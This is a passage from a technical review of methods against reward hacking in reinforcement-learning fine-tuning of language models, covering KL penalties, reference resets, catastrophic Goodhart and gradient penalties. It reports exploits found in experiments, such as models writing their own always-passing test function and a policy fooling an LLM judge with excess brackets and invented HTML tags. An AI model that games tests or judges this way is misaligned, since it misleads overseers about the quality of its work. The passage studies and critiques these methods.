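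It is unclear whether flat solutions are better, even when sharpness is corrected for scale. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in several collections of trained models. Among 56 image classifiers with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, sharpness was either almost uncorrelated with error or negatively correlated with it, and in some comparisons the flattest models did worst. In a collection made up of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and 71 fine-tuned versions of it, the flatter models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. Higher learning rates had made these models flatter but had also moved them further from the original model's robust features. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, so a flat solution there could come with lost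 abilities.

Their test with the language model BERT is the most relevant to exploitation. They took 50 copies that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning and did about equally well on ordinary test data. On HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies differed widely, with error rates from 45% to 95% in one part. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so the models that had learned the shortcut could not be identified by their flatness.

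Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. In a simple linear model, average adaptive sharpness amounts to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness to the largest of them. A solution with coefficients 2, 0 and 0 is therefore flatter than one with 1, 1 and 1 by the average measure, but sharper by the worst-case measure. The average measure is more useful when the true solution has few nonzero coefficients, and the worst-case measure when it has many of similar size. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

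These studies test whether a model does well on new data, while Ackermann and colleagues test whether a fixed proxy is accurate on a policy's own responses. A weak correlation between flatness and generalisation doesn't rule out a strong one between flatness and reward accuracy. But it does mean that the case for gradient penalties needs direct measurements of reward accuracy and can't rest on the general reputation of flat optima. One such measurement comes from the summarisation run in which Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient norm and the Bradley-Terry loss fall together.

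## Distance from a reference model: KL penalties and reference resets

The summarisation run used reference resets, a variant of the KL penalty that changes the reference model during training. Trainers have long used the ordinary penalty, which keeps the reference model fixed, as their main defence against reward exploitation.

### How true reward changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the scores from both models. The gold score rose at first and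 later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R_{gold}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The score is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, so the policy loses its whole gain at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline. The size of the policy mattered less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

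Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their proposed new law, for proxies whose accuracy depends on the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variance in their results.

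Divergence is still a poor measure of how much a policy exploits its reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, reaches its peak gold score at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning does. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

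### What the penalty adds to early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed, but could not explain, that PPO's built-in restraint, which keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial model.

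A strong enough KL penalty suppresses exploits, but it can also suppress learning. *ODIN* (2024) found that a larger penalty kept responses from growing excessively long but lowered the win score. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on coding tasks learned to define their own test function, which always passed. Without regularisation, up to 49.8% of responses combined this trick with an incorrect solution. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the trick, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

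Whether the KL penalty helps depends on the proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a small language model judged the answers, training without a penalty lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. With a rule-based check, which is harder to exploit, the 1.5B model's accuracy was about the same with or without the penalty, but the 0.5B model reached only 44.2% with it, compared with 52.1% without. They did not tune the penalty for these runs, so a weaker one might have reduced accuracy less.

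*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, addresses this trade-off by using an estimate of uncertainty to control how much of the KL penalty applies, so that the penalty doesn't restrict the policy unnecessarily.

### Errors that cost almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

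Their construction moves a small share $w$ of the policy's probability to responses whose proxy reward is at least $t$. If the reference model produces such responses with probability $q$, the change costs a divergence of about $w\log(w/q)$ and adds about $wt$ to the average proxy reward. With $w = 10/t$, the gain is always at least about 10. The cost depends on how quickly $q$ falls as $t$ grows:

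| Proxy reward $t$ | Share $w$ | KL cost if $q = t^{-2}$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the tail is heavy, the policy can therefore have a very high average proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference model. It behaves like the reference model nearly all the time, so its true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

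They prove the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that this independence does not seem to hold in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which can penalise rare extreme responses more heavily than KL. It is the average ratio of new to old probability under the new policy, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed column above, it is about 100 in every row, so the penalty no longer vanishes. (With $q = t^{-1.5}$ it would still vanish, only more slowly.) The paper applies the divergence to how often the policy visits each state, rather than to its individual actions. In several reward-exploitation benchmark environments, this method was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty and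 often gave a higher true reward.

It is unclear how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text. Only Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in reward.

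Catastrophic Goodhart also requires training to find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large. Catastrophic Goodhart can't happen when the reward is bounded, so a checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't cause it, although a policy can still exploit such a checker in ordinary ways. Given the theorem, a small KL divergence doesn't prove that a high proxy reward is genuine.

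### Which developers still use the penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and cites GLM-4.5 as an example. It reports that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates without causing over-optimisation or unstable training. *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, likewise reports no loss of stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, reports dropping the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs, so this decision is little evidence of whether the penalty was useful.

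Other developers kept the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. It also corrects the usual estimate of the divergence by reweighting the responses, because an older version of the policy generates them and the gradient of the penalty would otherwise be biased.

Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models trained with a penalty. The objective that *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls Kimi-style does contain a log-ratio of two policies, but it compares the new policy with the current one, $\pi_t$, instead of the initial model. On responses from the current policy, it fits the new one by least squares so that

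$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(R(x,y) - b_t(x)\big)$$

Here $1/\eta$ acts as the penalty strength and $b_t$ is a baseline. This restrains each update but sets no fixed limit on the total distance over a run.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. That term kept the policy close to the snapshot that had generated the current rollouts, so that the rollouts could be reused safely. The result therefore supports damping updates, but it isn't evidence that staying close to an initial model prevents exploitation.

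### Moving the reference

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy every $N$ steps. Ackermann and colleagues describe several predecessors with different aims. Elastic Reset (2023) keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model, so it resets the policy rather than the reference model.

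TR-DPO resets the reference model in DPO to stop preferred and rejected responses from both losing probability. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't arise in GRPO, which trains on the policy's own responses. ProRL (2025) trains reasoning models and resets the reference when the reward stops improving, because the KL penalty can eventually outweigh the reward.

If the penalty had merely become too strong, a weaker one should work as well. The mathematics makes this precise. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial model. The first training period has the optimum already given for a penalty of strength $\beta$:

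$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

After a reset, $\pi_1$ is the reference, so the next period's optimum is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each further period multiplies by the same factor. After $k$ periods, with a reset between each period and the next,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{kR(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/(\beta/k)}$$

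This is the optimum of a single run with penalty strength $\beta/k$. For example, if one response has a proxy reward 0.3 higher than another, a period with $\beta = 0.3$ multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by $e$, and five periods multiply them by $e^5$, or about 148. A single run with $\beta = 0.06$ does the same. The Kimi-style objective in effect resets the reference at every round, because with a suitable baseline each round's optimum is $\pi_t e^{\eta R}$, normalised.

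The ideal optimum therefore gives no reason to expect resets to reduce exploitation. As $k$ grows, $\beta/k$ approaches zero and the optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward, whether or not they are good. Real runs don't reach the optimum of every period, so if resets help, it must be because of the path that training takes.

### The summarisation experiments

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on the summarisation task that they also used to compare variants of the gradient penalty. The stronger reward model that judged the summaries, Skywork-Reward, has 8 billion parameters. It also labelled the preference data for the proxy, so it serves as the gold model here. The win rates were:

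| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth, which already had the highest win rate without them. With resets, the 1B Pythia model did better than the 2.8B model trained with a fixed reference.

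DPO hardly benefited from reference resets. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no reward model, and therefore no sharp reward peaks that flatness would help avoid. But overoptimisation in DPO follows the same curve as in ordinary RLHF, so DPO still has the problem that resets are supposed to reduce, even without a separate reward model.

They also compared two runs with the same ideal optimum, one using resets with $\beta = 0.3$ and the other a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.06$. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were roughly similar, as the derivation predicts, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. None of the constant penalty strengths they tried matched resets.

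Another experiment kept the initial model as the reference but lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in period $i$, which gives every period the same ideal optimum as resets do. This schedule did clearly better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. The gap between the schedule and resets is the paper's best evidence against the idea that the penalty only needs to weaken over time.

The results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, are less favourable. There GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and judged the responses, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its training win rate. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty with a 0.5B model, but 49.2% against 52.8% with a 3B model. For the 1.5B model they repeated the whole process three times, from supervised training onwards:

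| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |

Resets did best only in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. This fits poorly with the claim that resets protect against an inaccurate reward, but there were only three runs, and early stopping may have cut off the later periods in which resets should help most.

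### Why resets might work

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the implicit gradient regularisation that Barrett and Dherin described. They argue that this regularisation takes effect late in training, so each period between resets must continue after the reward has levelled off for the policy to settle in a flat region. They therefore reset at fixed intervals, whereas ProRL resets as soon as the reward stagnates.

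Their main evidence is a run with Pythia 1B. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward stabilised, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses all fell. The next period then started with a more accurate reward than the previous one had.

Their theory predicts this correlation. If the Bradley-Terry loss had risen as the gradient norm fell, that would have been evidence against the theory. But all the measurements come from one policy moving through the same cycle several times, so anything else that changes over the cycle could produce the same pattern.

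The reset itself is one such cause. At the end of a period, the reward gradient, which moves the policy towards new responses, roughly balances the penalty gradient, which moves it back towards the reference. A reset makes the policy and the reference identical, so the penalty gradient drops to zero and no longer offsets the reward gradient. The gradient norm of the full training loss then jumps, and falls as the two gradients come back into balance. This would happen even if the proxy were no flatter at the end of the period than at the start.

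The Bradley-Terry loss can also fall for a reason unrelated to flatness. When the policy's responses become more alike, the proxy's errors contribute less to the loss, as in the earlier example of a fully adopted exploit. Checking this would require measuring how much the responses vary. A better test of the theory would change the gradient norm directly while holding the KL penalty and reference model constant. An explicit gradient penalty comes closer to doing this.

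The strength of the implicit effect is also uncertain. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, Barrett and Dherin's implicit penalty is $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert g \rVert^2$. At the learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ that Ackermann and colleagues list for resets, this corresponds to $\gamma = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 200 times weaker than the weakest explicit penalty they tried on this task. Their explanation could still be right, because Adam can make the effective learning rate much larger when gradients are small, but they don't derive how strong the implicit penalty is under Adam.

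Ackermann and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the weakening penalty did worse than resets because it doesn't hold the policy near the good region found in the previous period. This explanation depends on where the reference is, and would apply even if the region weren't flat. It also fits Gao and colleagues' unexplained observation that staying close to a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimisation than staying close to the initial one.

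The effect of longer periods between resets doesn't settle the question. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer periods generally gave a higher gold reward at the same distance from the initial model. This fits the idea that training needs time to reach a flat region. However, a run that resets every 400 steps has only three resets, compared with seven at every 200, so its effective penalty is also stronger throughout. Ackermann and colleagues found that 400 steps took too much compute and mostly used 200.

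### Staying close to two policies at once

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the initial model and the current policy in one objective. They argue that ordinary RLHF confines the policy to the overlap of two regions: the KL penalty keeps it near the initial model, and clipping keeps it near the current policy. As training moves the current policy away from the initial one, the overlap shrinks and can exclude better policies. They use a weighted penalty instead:

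$$\mathbb{E}[A(x,y)] - \beta\big(\alpha D_{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0) + (1-\alpha) D_{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_t)\big)$$

This is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If the initial model gives a response a probability of 0.0001 and the current policy gives it 0.01, the reference with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives it about 0.006 before normalisation. The reference therefore changes continuously with the policy instead of jumping at each reset.

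Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a fixed reference, and $\alpha = 0$ gives a reset at every round. At values in between, the initial model still has some influence. If each round reached its optimum and the advantage were the reward minus a baseline, the rounds would converge to $\pi_0 e^{R/(\alpha\beta)}$, the optimum of an ordinary run with penalty strength $\alpha\beta$. With a reset at every round, the effective penalty keeps shrinking. In the experiments, lowering $\alpha$ improved performance but also made responses longer. At $\alpha = 0$, the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them had no end marker, which He and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

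Their algorithm, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), trains the policy to imitate its own sampled responses, each with the weight

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta},\ 20\right)$$

The first factor gives less weight to responses that have become much more probable than they were initially, and the second gives more weight to responses with high rewards. Limiting the weight to 20 worked best in the paper's tests. With $\beta = 0.05$ and advantages measured in standard deviations, a response whose probability hasn't changed reaches this limit once it is 0.15 above average, while one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. With this limit, DAR comes close to imitating the above-average responses and ignoring the rest. The initial model mainly raises the advantage needed by responses that were less probable initially.

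In one setting, Qwen2-7B was trained with a larger Qwen model as the judge and evaluated with GPT-4-Turbo. DAR's responses beat the initial model's in 92.4% of cases on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), while the two methods were nearly equal on harmless dialogue (85.8% against 85.5%). These figures are averages over three seeds. In a second setting, with a newer base model and different judges, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best alternative averaged 76.7%.

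He and colleagues also report that DAR achieves more reward for less KL regularisation, but that comparison is harder to interpret. They plot the weighted sum of the two divergences for DAR, but the divergence from the initial model for the other methods. When the new policy is still close to the current one, the weighted sum is roughly $\alpha$ times the divergence from the initial model, so DAR would look better even if its policy had moved just as far from that model.

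The benefit also comes partly from the form of the update. A version that optimised the same double penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning became unstable and its reward collapsed, while DAR remained stable. However, adding the double penalty to PPO raised its win rate on helpful dialogue from 80.9% to 88.4%, which is more direct evidence that the moving reference helps. The separate judges make it less likely that DAR only learned to score well with its training judge, but apart from the test with $\alpha = 0$, the experiments focus on overall quality rather than particular exploits.

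### Penalising changes only on the prompt

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty to the prompt but not to the response. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even in the prompt, which it does not generate. The method penalises differences between the model's predictions on the prompt and those of the reference model.

The model's predictions of the prompt depend on the same internal activations it uses to write its response. Keeping these predictions stable should therefore keep its representation of the task close to the original, while letting it learn new ways to solve the task. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any change in the response, including an improvement.

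In three tasks of different sizes, the prompt penalty kept exploitation under 3%, while exploitation under standard training rose as high as 100%. Accuracy against the correct answers was at least as high as with standard training, so the method seems to avoid the loss of learning that a strong ordinary penalty can cause.

In one further experiment, steering the model's activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low exploitation and high accuracy than steering them on the response. In another, copying prompt activations from one model to another could transfer exploitation or reduce it. Both results suggest that part of the exploit lies in how the trained model interprets the task. A policy could still learn an exploit without interpreting the prompt differently, for instance if a flawed judge rewarded a style that the model already uses. The prompt penalty would then have little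 change to penalise.

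## Experiments on whether the gradient penalty reduces exploitation

Ackermann and colleagues tested the explicit gradient penalty with learned reward models, rule-based checks and a language model judge. In the main comparisons, it replaces the KL penalty, so the results don't show whether adding it to an existing KL penalty would help.

### Reward accuracy under a stronger penalty

The gradient norm and the Bradley-Terry loss fell together in the reset experiments, but several things changed at once, so varying the penalty itself is a cleaner test. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model on the summarisation task with several penalty strengths, and measured the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of responses labelled by the gold reward model. Stronger penalties gave a lower loss. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which they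 did not observe with a KL penalty or with resets.

A fall in the loss below its initial value suggests that the policy moved towards responses that the proxy ranks more reliably. A penalty that only kept the policy from moving would also keep the loss low, because the proxy learned from the starting policy's responses, but the loss would stay near its initial value.

The loss could also have fallen because the penalised policy writes pairs of responses with wider gaps in quality, even if the proxy is no more accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect reward has an average loss of 0.66 on pairs whose true rewards differ by 0.5, and 0.19 on pairs whose true rewards differ by 3. The theory concerns only the excess above this minimum, and one could calculate that excess from the gold model's scores.

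### Instruction following with learned reward models

The main test with learned rewards used AlpacaFarm, the dataset of general instructions from the reset experiments. Ackermann and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on example responses. They then sampled pairs of responses from each model and had GPT-4.1 Nano choose the better response in each pair. The reward model for the 3B policy needed only 43,008 pairs. The reward models for the 0.5B and 1.5B policies were not accurate enough with that many, so the researchers trained them on 86,016.

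Reinforcement learning ran for up to 1,000 updates at 1.5B and up to 500 at the other sizes, with eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-4.1 Nano also provided the measure of true reward, by comparing the policy's responses to test prompts with reference responses. The win rates were:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
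| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size. It beat the KL penalty by 6.4 points at 3B, but by only 1.6 points at each of the two smaller sizes. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the difference between two independent win rates near 28% would have a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

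The 1.5B column comes from the second of three complete repetitions, each with its own fine-tuned starting policy and reward model. The gradient penalty scored 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% in the three repetitions. It beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, and the fact that it did so all three times is better evidence than any single gap. It beat reference resets by 6.0 and 2.1 points in the first two repetitions but scored 2.2 points lower than them in the third, which had the most accurate reward model.

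Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the gradient penalty is more robust to an inaccurate reward model. The comparison with resets fits this conclusion, since the gradient penalty did better than resets with the weaker reward models and worse with the strongest. The comparison with the KL penalty fits less well, because the lead was about the same in the third repetition as in the second. Three repetitions are also too few to establish a trend.

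Win rates varied more between repetitions than between regularisation methods. With the KL penalty, the win rate rose from 25.1% in the first repetition to 38.5% in the third, while no two methods differed by more than 6 points within a repetition. The starting policy changed between repetitions along with the reward model, so the reward model may not account for all of the difference. Still, someone with limited time for training would probably do well to improve the reward model before choosing a penalty.

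Two features of the design limit what these win rates can show about exploitation. First, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and measured true reward. If it favours confident answers, for example, the reward model learns the same bias, and a policy that exploits that bias gets a higher win rate. The test therefore detects exploitation of the reward model's mistakes in imitating GPT-4.1 Nano, but not of GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases. Second, responses could be at most 106 tokens long, which limited the familiar exploit of writing ever longer answers.

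Stopping each run early, based on its training win rate, is a defence against exploitation because it uses the true reward to end the run before the damage grows. A method that prevents exploitation could therefore have the same win rate as one that only delays it past the stopping point. The comparison fairly tests how good a policy each method can produce when the trainer can monitor the true reward, but it is much weaker evidence about runs that are not stopped early.

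### Format and correctness on school mathematics

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B-Instruct and 1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with rule-based rewards. A correct answer earned up to 2 points. The policy could earn another 0.5 for giving an integer, 0.5 for matching tags, 1 for following the required layout apart from whitespace, and 1 for following it exactly.

Formatting was therefore worth up to 3 points, more than correctness. A wrong answer with perfect formatting earned 3 points, the same as a right answer that was an integer and had matching tags but failed both layout checks. If a group contained only these two responses, both advantages would be zero, so the update would not favour the right answer.

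The table gives test-set accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues always measured with a rule. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which a language model replaced the correctness rule during training. The 0.5B figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds, and the 1.5B figures have no reported spread.

| Method | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
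|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 4 points at 0.5B and 3 points at 1.5B, compared with no penalty. The gain at 0.5B is large relative to the variation between seeds, so the penalty probably does improve accuracy at that size in these settings.

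The 0.5B policy trained with the gradient penalty followed the required format slightly less well than the one trained without it. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as less exploitation. They say the unregularised policy optimised the easier formatting reward at the expense of accuracy, and they consider this a kind of reward hacking even though neither reward can be hacked on its own.

Calling this exploitation stretches the term. The unregularised 0.5B policy's accuracy rose from 3% to 52%, so its true reward increased a great deal, though less than it could have. The policy's behaviour also matched the reward it was trained on, which gave formatting more weight than correctness. A trainer who cares mainly about correct answers could reduce the weight of the formatting terms, which doesn't require computing a second gradient.

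The formatting terms also tend to lose their influence without any intervention. Once every rollout in a group has perfect formatting, these terms add the same amount to every reward and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. The experiment does support the claim that the gradient penalty helped a policy balance a reward with several parts and restricted learning less than the KL penalty did.

### Hard and easy questions on MATH

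Ackermann and colleagues looked for a subtler failure by training the 1.5B model on the MATH dataset with a rule-based reward. The model's accuracy was 46.3% before training, 54.8% after training without a penalty and 57.6% after training with the gradient penalty. The experiment did not include a KL baseline.

They then grouped the test questions by how often the original model solved questions with the same subject and difficulty label. The results were:

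| Initial accuracy of the group | At the start | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient penalty, step 250 | Gradient penalty, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

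At step 250 the two policies were less than a point apart in every group. After that, the unregularised policy got worse in every group except the easiest, while the penalised policy improved slightly in all five. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can "hack" even a rule-based reward by concentrating on the easiest questions, and that the gradient penalty avoids this.

The late decline is clear enough, but the description of it is questionable. Accuracy fell most in the second-easiest group, by 2.3 points, and least in the hardest, by 0.9 points. Relative to accuracy at step 250, the hardest group did fall most, by about 6% compared with 3% for the second-easiest, but a general deterioration that spared the questions the model already found very easy would produce much the same pattern.

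The training algorithm doesn't obviously favour easy questions either. When a policy solves a question with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a correct answer, its average absolute advantage is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.18 whether the policy solves the question 10% or 90% of the time. The pressure is greatest on questions that the policy solves half the time, where the value is 0.5.

Ordinary overfitting is another explanation. The batch size was 1,024, with eight rollouts per problem. If that size counts responses, 1,000 updates used 128,000 problems, counting repeats, which is far more than MATH contains. A policy that sees the same problems many times can keep improving on them while it gets worse on new ones. If the training reward rose over those steps, this would fit the broad definition of exploitation, but the policy would not have found a flaw in the checker, and new training problems would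 fix the overfitting.

The distinction matters for the theory because researchers developed gradient penalties to improve performance on new data, so a penalty could prevent this decline without making the proxy any more accurate. Besides checking correctness, the reward on MATH gave up to 1 extra point for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as numbered lists, bullet points and words like "First" and "Finally". Some of the late decline could come from optimising for those points, and the test accuracies can't distinguish this from overfitting.

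### Fooling a judge with brackets and tags

The experiment with a language model as judge is the clearest test of exploitation, because the proxy reward had a real flaw and an independent rule supplied the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues used GSM8K again, but trained with rewards from Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct instead of the correctness rule.

The judge's prompt contained the problem, the policy's reasoning and answer, the correct solution, and one worked example. The judge wrote a one-sentence judgement and gave scores from 1 to 5 for correctness and coherence. The correctness score, rescaled to between 0 and 2, replaced the rule's points, and the formatting rewards did not change.

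The judge was given the correct solution, so it had little more to do than compare two numbers, and it was told that the answer it was grading might contain mistakes. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy still learned to fool the judge, whose scores rose sharply while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then declined. Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy was adding excessive brackets and inventing HTML tags. Such a response could open like an ordinary solution, with a numbered list of given values.

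The judge's prompt used tags to mark where the policy's answer ended and the correct solution began. The trick may have worked because invented tags made it harder for a small model to tell the two apart, but this is only a guess.

The damage was worst for the larger policy, which was the same size as its judge. Training without a penalty destroyed an ability the model already had. With the gradient penalty, its accuracy reached 67.8%, 12 points higher than with the KL penalty. At 0.5B, accuracy was 17 points higher with the gradient penalty than with the KL penalty, a difference about six times the larger of the two standard deviations. The KL penalty's 3.5-point lead over no penalty was within the noise.

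This is the strongest evidence that the gradient penalty can reduce exploitation, but the protection is partial. Where a reliable check exists, using it works better than adding the penalty. Replacing the judge with the rule and using no penalty gave 52.1% at 0.5B and 72.9% at 1.5B, while keeping the judge and adding the gradient penalty gave 41.0% and 67.8%.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained the 0.5B policy with two stronger judges, a 3B model from the same family and the newer Qwen3 4B Instruct-2507. With the gradient penalty, the policy trained on the 1.5B judge's scores did about as well as an unpenalised one trained with a stronger judge. They present the penalty as a way to save money on judges. It would be at least as useful where no stronger judge is available, for instance when the policy is already among the best models. The experiment did not test that case, since its task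 was easy and much larger judges were available.

It is less certain how the penalty protects the policy. In the earlier example of a policy with two possible responses, the penalty slowed the learning of a behaviour until the policy used it half the time. At the start of the 1.5B run, the policy already solved more than a third of the problems, while the trick with tags was presumably rare. The penalty could then have favoured correct solutions because they were more common, which would delay the exploit without reducing the incentive to use it. This explanation is weaker at 0.5B, where the penalty still helped even though only 3% of answers were correct at first.

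### A rising gradient norm as a warning

In the unregularised 0.5B run with the judge, the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. Ackermann and colleagues take this to confirm that steep regions are linked to inaccurate rewards. The rise could also be useful in practice, because a trainer can track the gradient norm without knowing the true reward.

The rise may have another cause. In the two-response policy, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of responses that use the exploit. As $p$ goes from 1% to 50%, the gradient grows from about 0.01 to 0.25, because more groups contain both successful exploits and ordinary responses, whose rewards differ. A correct method that spread through the policy at the same speed would have the same effect. The rise in the gradient norm may therefore show that the policy is changing quickly, whether for better or worse.

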